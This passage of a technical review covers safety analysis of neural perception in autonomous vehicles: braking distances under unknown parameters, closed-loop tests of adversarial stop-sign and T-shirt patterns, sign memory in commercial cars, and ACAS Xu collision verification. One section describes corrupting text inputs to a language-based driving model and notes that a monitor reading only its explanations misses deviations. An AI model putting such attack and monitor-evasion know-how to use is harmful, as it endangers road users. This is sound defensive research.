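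A second network, Inception-v3, misclassified the two pictures that Dreossi and colleagues discussed in 2018, the harmless distant car and the dangerously close one. The 2017 paper also describes an isolated Inception-v3 error at 4.88 m, apparently the picture of the close car. In that paper the error is harmless, because the controller uses the radar instead of the camera at that distance, and a car that starts 4.88 m from the obstacle at 4 mph or more will crash whether or not the network is right. The error could be dangerous in a car that relies on its camera at short range, so whether even this standard example of a harmful error is harmful depends on a detail of the system model.

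In another simulator, the brake depended entirely on a network that detected cows. The network classified 95% of its validation pictures correctly, but most of the misclassified pictures that the researchers ran through the system led to a collision. With versions of the network retrained on such pictures, the car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed because it began to brake earlier.

### Braking distance when the brakes are unknown

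These studies used a complete model of the car. An analyst who lacks one fact, such as how strong the brakes are, can still reach some conclusions by working through the plausible values. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, give the braking distance as

d = v·T + u·v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, T the system's response delay, u a friction factor and a the maximum deceleration.

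Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with no delay and u = 1. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m. To stop at least 2 m from the obstacle, it must detect it from at least 20.75 m away. If it brakes at 3.4 m/s², it needs about 33.1 m to stop, so the required detection distance rises to about 35.1 m.

Now suppose the analyst knows only that the deceleration lies somewhere between these two values, and has an attack that hides the obstacle until the car is close. The outcome depends on where the detector first reports the obstacle:

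| First detection | Deceleration needed | Car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Car that brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.96 m/s² | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 28 m | 4.33 m/s² | Stops too late | Stops in time |
| 18 m | 7.03 m/s² | Stops too late | Stops too late |

A claim that the detector is good enough for every such car must use 35.1 m, the figure for the weakest brakes. The attack defeats every such car only if the misses continue until the car is closer than 20.75 m, the figure for the strongest brakes. If the misses end between those two distances, the attack defeats some cars and not others. More testing of the detector won't show which, because that depends on each car's brakes.

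The general rule is to quantify over all plausible contexts. Let C be the set of system contexts that fit everything the analyst knows.

- To claim that the system is safe, the analyst must show that it is safe in every context in C, so the context least favourable to safety decides.
- To claim that an attack causes a failure whatever the context, the analyst must show a failure in every context in C, so the context most favourable to safety decides.
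- To claim only that an attack could cause a failure, one context in C is enough.

Many disputes over whether an attack is "real" come from confusing the last two claims. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies the rule for safety claims to conditions such as light and weather. It counts a system as safe only if the system meets its requirement under every condition in a stated set.

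The region of uncertainty also depends on the unknown strength of the brakes. Suppose a bend hides the obstacle until the car is 25 m away. The car with strong brakes can stop if the detector works, so a detector error matters. But the car with weak brakes breaches the requirement even with a perfect detector, so improving the network would not help.

The analyst can also report how hard the car would have to brake because of each error, and let someone who knows the brakes judge whether it could. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for missed objects by calculating the peak deceleration needed to avoid hitting each one, without a model of the car's planning software. In the table, the object missed until it is 28 m away requires 4.33 m/s², which any carmaker can compare with its own figures.

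Testing the two ends of the range is enough here because stronger brakes always help this car. Other quantities can have less consistent effects. Cleaveland and colleagues construct a case in which a faster car is safer. Its controller brakes at 3 m/s² when the obstacle is more than 11 m away and at 10 m/s² when it is closer. The detector makes one attempt per second and detects the obstacle half the time. From 20 m away, a car at 9 m/s avoids a collision with probability 0.50, compared with only 0.34 for a car at 8 m/s, because the faster car is within 11 m by the second attempt, so a detection then triggers full braking. An analyst who tested only the highest plausible speed would miss the worse case. Unless an unknown clearly has an effect in only one direction, the analyst has to search its whole range, and with several unknowns, their combinations too.

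The braking example leaves out response delay. A delay of half a second would add 7.5 m to both detection distances. The example also assumes a level road, constant deceleration, a single sensor, no help from the driver, and a detector that never loses the obstacle once it has found it. Finally, it assumes that the controller brakes at the first detection. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured an average delay of 0.6 s after a vehicle ahead had vanished and reappeared, because the controller treated it as new. At 15 m/s, a car travels 9 m in that time.

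Some misses matter less than the example suggests. In a case analysed in *The missing link* (2021), braking was dangerously interrupted only if at least 14 frames were missed. Even two separate groups of nine missed frames were harmless, because tracking software bridged the gaps. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than how often objects were detected overall.

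### When "always wrong" is not the worst case

Step 2 of the method treats a network that is always wrong as the worst possible network. Dreossi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they "expected" U⁻ to lie inside U⁺, which is weaker than a proof. In some systems, a network whose errors vary does more damage than one that is consistently wrong.

The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona suggests how a simulation could miss a dangerous situation. US accident investigators found that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The software labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times and failed to predict her path. According to *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, the software restarted its tracking with every new label, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. If it had kept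 one wrong label, it might have tracked her movement. A simulation with a consistently wrong classifier could therefore have put this situation in U⁻, and the analyst would never have searched it for errors.

A network can also be wrong in different ways. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) separates misses, after which a car may fail to brake, from false alarms, after which it may brake unnecessarily. An obstacle detector that is always wrong produces both. But the region of uncertainty covers only the harms that the requirement describes, so it leaves out unnecessary braking, which does not breach the 2 m requirement. For a network that estimates distances, "always wrong" does not describe a single behaviour, because the estimate could be too long or too short, by any amount.

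Later work replaces the always-wrong network with models better suited to the system. In 2024, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath described how to substitute either a worst-case or a probabilistic model for the perception network. A worst-case model can allow any output at any moment, including a label that keeps changing. This makes it safer than the always-wrong model for ruling errors out, but it will also flag many output sequences that no real network would produce.

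A probabilistic model gives a more realistic picture if its numbers are right. Cleaveland and colleagues used 500 simulated drives to estimate how often YOLOv3, an object detector, finds a stationary car at each distance, given its last three results. They also ran 300 complete braking tests from 160 m at 20 m/s, and the approaching car crashed in 20. It would have crashed in all 300 with a detector that never found the obstacle, because the controller brakes only after a detection. We therefore learn little about how likely harm is by considering only a detector that always works or one that never does.

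Two papers guard against errors in these estimates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces single detection probabilities with cautious models of them and applies the method to an emergency brake. Its guarantee still assumes that the true probabilities fit the chosen type of model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model for each kind of environment from recorded data and bounds the system's probability of error no matter how the environment switches between those kinds.

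*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks the system with perfect perception, as Dreossi's method does, which exposes faults in the controller. An algorithm then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the system is still safe, rather than guessing at the worst network. The weakest assumption is the one that forbids no more than necessary. Engineers can use it to test the network or to monitor its outputs while the system runs.

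### From failed searches to proofs

A system may still have a failure even if compositional falsification finds none. Dreossi and colleagues say one can't expect to prove that the kind of system they studied is correct. They estimated U⁺ and U⁻ from a finite number of simulations. Their interpolated map of where each network fails disagreed with the actual network on 8.7% of 300 test pictures for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. The pictures showed one road and one car and varied in only three ways, so the search could not find an error caused by rain or by a cyclist. They also set the link between a picture and a distance by hand, and if that link is wrong, the analyst searches the wrong pictures.

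In 2018 the same group noted that the scheme could in principle deliver a proof, if the tools for both the network and the system were strong enough. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) takes this route. Let N be the network, S the software around it and W the physical world. From the system requirement Φ, engineers derive a specification ψ for the network alone. They then prove two statements separately:

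ψ(N), and
for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

The first is that the network meets its specification, and the second is that the system is safe with any component that meets that specification. In the braking example, ψ might require the network to report every obstacle within 35.1 m, which would cover all the cars in the range.

With a camera, ψ is hard to write down because obstacles, like stop signs, have no written specification. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), whose test cases include an emergency brake in a driving simulator, points out that verifying a closed loop requires every component to be open to analysis, and a real camera isn't. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* therefore replaces the camera with a generative network, which draws a picture from the car's state and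 numbers representing conditions such as lighting. Verification tools can then analyze the whole loop but, as with learned perturbation sets, only for pictures the generator can draw.

Seshia's group has extended the simulation approach from finding failures to estimating how often a requirement holds. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) divide the environment into parts instead of separating the network from the rest of the system. They simulated a car 1,000 times on each of four pieces of road: a straight, a bend, an intersection and a roundabout. From these runs they estimated how often the car would meet each requirement on seven longer routes. For a requirement that the car not crawl for more than three time steps, the estimates came within 0.054 of the probabilities from direct simulation.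 For a requirement about steering, one estimate was off by 0.116. The separate simulations had not adequately covered the states in which the car leaves one piece of road and enters the next.

All these methods need some model of the system. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) objects that closed-loop verification requires explicit equations for how the system moves, and instead predicts the chance of staying safe directly from sequences of camera images. This avoids the equations but still needs images from the system in operation. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list the fidelity of simplified models among the field's open problems.

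An analyst with neither a detailed model nor recordings can use a range of simple models, as in the braking example, and compute a region of uncertainty for each. An error could matter if it falls in any of these regions, so the less the analyst knows about the system, the more errors they have to investigate.

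## Checking whether an attack on perception changes what the car does

An error in the region of uncertainty could cause harm, so the analyst has to check whether it does. A car's camera takes many pictures of a stop sign, and other software combines the detections before the car brakes. An attack that hides the sign in most pictures may not change how the car drives, while one that hides it in fewer pictures may make the car run the sign every time.

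### An attack with 71% success and no violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop sign detection change what the car does. They used three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, each of which puts a printed pattern on the sign so that a detector misses it. The original papers had measured success only on individual frames of the camera's video. The researchers tested five combinations of these attacks with four detectors (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN).

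The researchers printed full-size signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. For each of nine distance ranges, they calculated the detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector found the sign, using at least 400 frames for each rate. They then used these rates in a driving simulator. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections at that distance.

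The detector's output passed through three more stages before it affected the simulated car's movements. A tracker linked detections of the same object across successive frames. A planner from Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, chose what the car should do, and a controller carried out the plan. The car approached the stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, and made ten runs at each speed from random starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

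None of the five attacks caused a violation, including RP2 on YOLOv2, which had the highest component-level success rate at 71.2%. The two attacks on YOLOv3 reached about 53%, FTE on YOLOv5 reached 41.0%, and SIB on Faster R-CNN reached only 5.2%.

At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, just before the braking point, YOLOv3 still detected the sign altered by the SIB attack in 90.4% of frames. A tracker starts following an object after the detector finds it in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after several consecutive misses (six in Apollo's settings). If the detector misses 9.6% of frames independently, the chance that six given frames are all misses is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. The tracker was therefore still following the sign when the car had to brake.

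The 71.2% success rate for RP2 is also inflated, because it weights nine distance ranges equally and in this test YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Five of the nine ranges therefore count as almost complete successes for the attack. Averaged in the same way, an unaltered stop sign would have a "success rate" of about 66%. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Readers need to know the miss rate without an attack before they can draw any conclusion from a high attack success rate.

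Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The simulator also deleted each detection independently, whereas real misses tend to come in groups because neighbouring frames look almost the same. Long gaps matter more than scattered misses, so the method may have understated the harm the attacks can do.

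### Attacks designed around the car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks so that they worked best at the distances where a missed sign affects the driving. That range starts where the detector can first find the sign and ends where the car can no longer stop in time. The table compares the original and redesigned versions:

| Attack and detector | Component success | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
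|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The dashes mark speeds the researchers left out because the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign. At those speeds the problem is the detector's range, and an attack makes little difference.

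For FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, component success rose by about half, while violations went from none to every run. The jump was even more abrupt for an intermediate version of RP2, which contained only part of the redesign. The car ran the sign in 90% of runs at 25 mph, although component success was 74.2%, just three points above the original. Within the distances that mattered, component success had risen from 33.1% to 54.7%, a kind of change that an average over all distances can hide almost completely.

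Speed also mattered, because a car at 25 mph needs only about 10 m to stop. An attack at that speed has to keep the sign hidden until the car is close, where the patterns worked poorly. The 10% result for YOLOv5 at 25 mph came only after a further adjustment to the pattern.

The original attack's effect on the car also depended on the brakes, even with the same detector. By the formula for braking distance, a car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and about 36 m if it brakes at 3.4 m/s². The original attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in less than 12% of frames between 15 and 25 m from the sign, but in at least 96% beyond 30 m. The car never ran the sign with the stronger brakes, but with the weaker ones it did so in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

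Some of those violations might have happened without an attack, though. YOLOv5 detected an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, and the published results for weaker brakes don't include an unaltered sign for comparison. The redesigned attack depended much less on the tracker and brakes, succeeding in 98% of runs on average across six combinations of the two, compared with 18% for the original.

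The finding that published attacks had no effect on driving applies only to stop signs. Wang and colleagues also tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector. Across three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. With the original pattern and YOLOv5, the collision rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 60% at 35 mph. The researchers added the patterns to real video digitally instead of printing them, and they don't give a collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. With YOLOv2, the car hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 and 35 mph, but that model detects stop signs only at short range, so the shirt may not explain all of those collisions.

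The study assumed throughout that the attacker knew the detector's parameters and that the car had no map or second sensor to check the camera against, and both assumptions favour the attacker.

### Tests on commercial cars

Few studies follow an attack as far as the vehicle's behaviour. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) selected 50 papers to read from the 9,748 results of a broad search, and kept 21. Eighteen concern cars and three concern drones, and most of the tests took place in simulators. Most of the attacks target perception, and none targets a network for localisation or low-level control.

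In most of these papers, the attacker has full access to the network but can observe the surrounding system only from outside, so the attacker lacks much the same knowledge as the analyst. In many of the attacks, the attacker causes some error and then watches what the vehicle does. The errors also vary more than a reader could tell from an attack success rate. For example, a test that counted only missed objects would not detect SlowTrack, an attack that adds fake objects to slow the perception software down and that made vehicles crash in 95% of attempts.

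Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that reported no vehicle failure. The 21 papers they included therefore show that attacks can cause such failures, but we can't use them to estimate how often an attack causes none.

A test on real cars gives a better idea of whether an attack changes what the car does. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the stop-sign study, borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. They drove each car at 5 mph past altered signs on the roof of a car park. Because outsiders can't inspect the cars' detectors, the researchers developed the patterns for the signs on two public detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

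The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, three times each. They used the three attacks, two detectors, and stop signs, speed-limit signs or both, depending on which the car recognises. A run succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. In 28 of the 30 combinations, no run succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the patterns mostly on other academic detectors.

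The attack worked every time in the remaining two combinations, both of which involved the stop sign and the same car. One used RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. An analyst relying on the published rates would have focused on the wrong attack.

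The overall rate of 6.67% is an average over one car that two patterns fooled reliably and three cars that no pattern fooled, so it is a poor estimate of the risk to the driver of any one of them. Three runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%.

The test also measured only what the car displayed, so it doesn't show how the car or the driver would respond to a missing sign. It left out the redesigned attacks from the stop-sign study because nobody had shown that they worked on unknown detectors. The car was also moving at 5 mph, which means it took about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. The detector therefore had far more time to find the sign than it would have on a road, which made the sign harder to hide.

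### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed and found that some cars store a sign after detecting it. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, then hid the sign for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

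Sign memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, the attack has to succeed only once. Suppose a car has m such moments as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(hiding succeeds) = pᵐ
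P(faking succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.9 and m = 10, hiding succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Faking fails only if all ten attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, so it succeeds almost every time. The average success rate per frame would be 90% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues use a version of these formulas in which p can vary with distance. With full access to the detector, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of keeping the sign out of memory is only 6.6%. SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its faking attack, but when memory is included, the estimated success rate is 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

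The formulas assume that the moments are independent, which is doubtful because all the moments in one approach share the same printed pattern, detector and light. Suppose the pattern always works in half of all approaches, perhaps because the light is favourable, and works at each moment with probability 0.8 in the other half. The average is still 0.9, but hiding now succeeds in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 55%, of approaches. If the attack instead works at either all ten moments or none, with the same average, hiding and faking both succeed 90% of the time.

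If an attack succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten moments, and the moments aren't assumed to be independent, hiding can succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time and faking from 90% to 100%. Hiding is never more likely to succeed than faking when both have the same success rate at each moment, but the 35% figure for hiding, which assumes independence, is just one possible value.

The commercial test gives some evidence about this, because two patterns each fooled one car in all three runs. Suppose that car had 20 moments per approach in which it could store the stop sign. Each pattern then had to succeed at all 60 moments. If the moments were independent, that would be unlikely unless p, the chance of success at each moment, was above about 95%. So either the patterns worked nearly all the time on this detector, or success at one moment made success at the next more likely. In both cases,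 the most important factor is whether the pattern fools that car's detector at all.

Memory may not explain many of the 28 failures. The one car without memory resisted all six patterns that the researchers tried on it, and the car that two patterns fooled has memory. Many of the patterns could have failed simply because they were developed on a public detector and never worked on the car's own detector. Wang and colleagues could see only the display, so they could not tell the two causes apart. The evidence supports no more than their claim that memory is a potential major factor.

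### Driving models with fewer stages

Newer driving systems often replace several of these stages with one network. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, so there may be no separate tracker to fill in missed detections and no stored list of signs. This leaves fewer points where a perception error can be corrected before it affects the car's driving.

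In 2026, *AD²* tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130 m route in the simulator CARLA. The attacks affected only the cameras. One blurred the images, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can do, another added ghost objects through small pixel changes, and a third imitated electromagnetic interference. The main result was a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

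Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47. Blurring one frame in eleven, fewer than two per second, still cut Transfuser's score to 36, but Interfuser's only to 70. The study attributes Interfuser's better results to its safety controller, which restricts the commands the car may carry out. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

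The other results are erratic. Strong interference in every frame reduced Transfuser's score to 0.26, but the same interference in every fourth frame left it at 100. Interfuser scored 100 under three interference settings, which was better than its score without an attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The study covers one route and reports no repeated runs, so chance could explain much of this variation. The large drops under continuous blur are more convincing than the smaller differences.

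The score also combines outcomes that a safety analyst has to consider separately. When Transfuser scored 0.26, it had no recorded collisions or traffic violations, but it left its lane and got stuck almost immediately. Whether that is dangerous depends on where the car stops and what is behind it.

Language-based driving models also take text as an input, and that text can contain errors. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which take in camera video and text and produce a written explanation and a path. They left the video unchanged and corrupted the text with random capital letters, scrambled words and wrong characters, such as a faulty speech recogniser might produce. They applied one random corruption at each step of a simulated drive and did not search for the most harmful one.

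The corrupted text pushed Alpamayo 1 off its normal path in 72% of 50 clips and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. A clip counted as a deviation only if the car's position error exceeded its error in an undisturbed run by a set amount for several steps. Most of these deviations did not end in a crash. Alpamayo 1 changed path in 36 clips but had only about three or four more collisions than without the corruption. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corruptions made it do so less often.

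Even in a model with few stages, many errors can be harmless because the road is often wide enough or nothing is in the way. In tests without feedback, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the model's written explanation often changed a lot when its path changed little, and vice versa. A monitor that checks only the explanation would therefore miss some dangerous deviations.

A simple program that cleaned up the text before it reached Alpamayo 1 reduced the share of attacks that changed the model's explanation from 83.6% to 42.8%. An analyst who tested the model alone would not know whether a given car has such a filter.

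### Running the test with missing facts

The test should begin with the system requirement and a run without the attack under otherwise identical conditions. The number of runs needed depends on the claim. To support a claim that the violation rate is below 5%, the analyst needs about 60 runs without a violation. This is quick in a simulator but slow with a real car. On the car park roof, three attempts with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car.

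The analyst should also check that the test software uses the network's output to control the car. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Its default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, which could make an attack on the model's steering look harmless. The benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still (the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models), so an attack that made a car stop could appear to improve its driving.

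Timing can also distort the result. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes attacks on small physical cars that follow a track. One attack recalculated its pixel changes in several steps while the car was driving. It affected the steering but also slowed the car's computer. To isolate the effect of the altered pixels, an analyst has to measure the effect of the delay separately, for instance by running the same calculations without changing the picture.

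Tests on replayed drives can lead an analyst to pick the wrong defence, so they can't replace closed-loop tests. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two planners on dangerous scenes. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, retraining on the set of scenes that gave the best results on replayed attacks left the closed-loop collision rate at 38.8%, slightly above the original 37.5%. Retraining on another set, tailored to the planner, cut the rate to 19.2%, even though it gave worse results on the replayed attacks.

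If a published attack fails in the closed loop, the analyst should adapt it to the assumed system and test it again before concluding that the system is safe, because a real attacker could adapt it too.

Of the facts an analyst may have to guess, the distance at which the car must react changed the conclusion most often in these studies. That distance depends mainly on speed and braking strength, which the car's owner can often supply without revealing any software. If the owner can't, the analyst can include a table of attack success by distance so that someone else can apply the right value later.

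How quickly the car stores a detection, and for how long, can also reverse the verdict. Suppose a car at 35 mph can detect a sign from 30 m away, so the sign is in range for about 1.9 seconds. Suppose also that an attack hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each moment. The formula gives the attack an 82% chance of success if the car needs a full second of detections to store the sign, but less than 2% if a single frame is enough, at 20 frames per second. Wang and colleagues showed that one second is enough for three commercial cars, but they don't know how much less would suffice, and their estimates average over the whole range.

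Independence is least plausible between single frames, so the 2% is probably too low. Without access to the software, the analyst can narrow the range by showing the car a sign for shorter and shorter times, hiding it, and driving past. Other safeguards, such as a map, a second sensor or a safety controller, are harder to detect from outside, so the analyst has to test with and without them, as with the unknown radar in the emergency brake.

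## Checking a network that passes its own tests inside the control loop

An attack can fool a detector in most pictures without changing how the car drives. Conversely, a system sometimes fails even though the network it acts on does well in every test of the network's outputs. A well-studied example is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

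### ACAS Xu and open-loop properties

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: no turn, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The standard design reads the advisory from lookup tables. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the tables in about 3 MB. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine ranges) determine which network runs. That network picks the next advisory from the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

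An open-loop property concerns a single run of a network, regardless of what its output leads to. One such property for ACAS Xu says that if the other aircraft, called the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching, the network must advise a turn. If X is the set of inputs that describe such encounters, the network N must satisfy

N(x) ≠ "no turn" for every x in X.

Verification tools can tackle this problem directly because each input is five numbers and the networks are small. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list them at about 13,000 parameters.

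A proof of this property would not show that the aircraft stay apart. Networks that alternated between advising weak left and weak right turns would satisfy it every second while the drone flew almost straight at the intruder. The property also doesn't cover intruders that approach from the side or from behind, or whether the drone can turn far enough in time. The actual safety requirement is that the aircraft never come within 500 ft of each other horizontally while they have no vertical separation. This is a closed-loop property, so the analysis has to include the aircraft as well as the networks.

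### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove this requirement for the 45 networks. Their method, backward reachability, starts from the collisions and works out how the aircraft could have got there:

1. Divide all collision states into cells by position, speed and heading. The first grid used steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. With five possible previous advisories and two cases for vertical movement, this gave 1,267,200 sets of states to check.
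2. For each set, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force. The drone's turns follow simple equations, so this calculation is exact.
3. Check whether the networks would have issued that advisory. Round the earlier states to grid cells, run the networks once on each cell, and discard the cells where they advise something else.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the remaining cells. If none remain, the system can't reach that collision. If the chain leads back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range, then an ordinary encounter can end in a collision, at least in the rounded system.
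5. Replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they don't, halve one of the grid steps and search again.

Step 3 takes little computation because rounding gives every state in a cell the same input. One ordinary run of the network therefore replaces a proof about all the states in the cell. The size and design of the network hardly affect how difficult this step is.

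Bak and Tran showed that repeated refinement must eventually produce either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real counterexample. A proof about the rounded system doesn't cover the original one. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to the product by building the rounding into it, but this would reduce performance somewhat and make the product behave like a large lookup table again.

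The analysis used assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A proof of safety under these assumptions doesn't cover a real intruder that turns. But the assumptions make a counterexample more convincing, because real intruders sometimes do fly straight, and a bad sensor or slow response can't have caused the collision.

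### The collisions and the limited proof

The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | Length of encounter | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | The drone was already clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. |
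| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the networks kept advising a right turn in the final seconds. |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | The advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. |

The second encounter is the most worrying. The intruder comes from behind, and the starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if the drone had flown straight on. With the networks' advice, they came within 254 ft of each other. Developers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of collisions in simulation, but a system can do that and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

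In the fourth encounter, the likely cause is how the system encodes the intruder's direction. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the drone, the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the situation has barely changed. A robustness test that makes small changes to the input on one side of this jump would never reach the other side.

Random simulation also found collisions, but not the extreme ones. An average of 17 in every 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude ended in a collision. In 150 million such encounters, the fastest drone that collided was flying at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s.

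Bak and Tran then tried narrower conditions. For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, around the speed of sound, they used a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees to prove the rounded system safe. The proof took about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and refining the grid further led to the third collision in the table.

Even this proof has a gap, because it checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, get 2,400 ft closer between checks, and the collision zone is only 1,000 ft across. The proof covers so many starting positions that a missed collision is unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out.

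All of these results concern an early prototype. The standard ACAS Xu design uses the tables, so the results don't show that the fielded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their study doesn't show whether the tables would have avoided the same collisions.

Clavière and colleagues had analysed the networks in the other direction, forwards from the start of each encounter, and covered every moment instead of one per second. They fixed the drone's speed at 700 ft/s and the intruder's at 600 ft/s, and assumed that the sensors detect an intruder at 8,000 ft. In about 12 days of computing, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the possible starting states. The analysis did not determine whether the rest are safe or unsafe. For intruders that approached from the front left or front right, the share proved safe was only around 75%, so a test with the intruder directly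 ahead would have missed the cases that were hardest to prove safe.

### Why acceptable outputs can lead to a failure

Small errors can add up. In the second encounter, the networks advised 49 weak right turns and five strong ones. None turned the drone by more than 3 degrees, but together they turned it by 88.5 degrees, into the intruder's path.

Whether errors add up depends on the rest of the loop. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a runway, and each decision pushes it 0.1 m to the right of where it should be. Let d be the distance from the centre line, and suppose that

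d(next) = a · d + 0.1,

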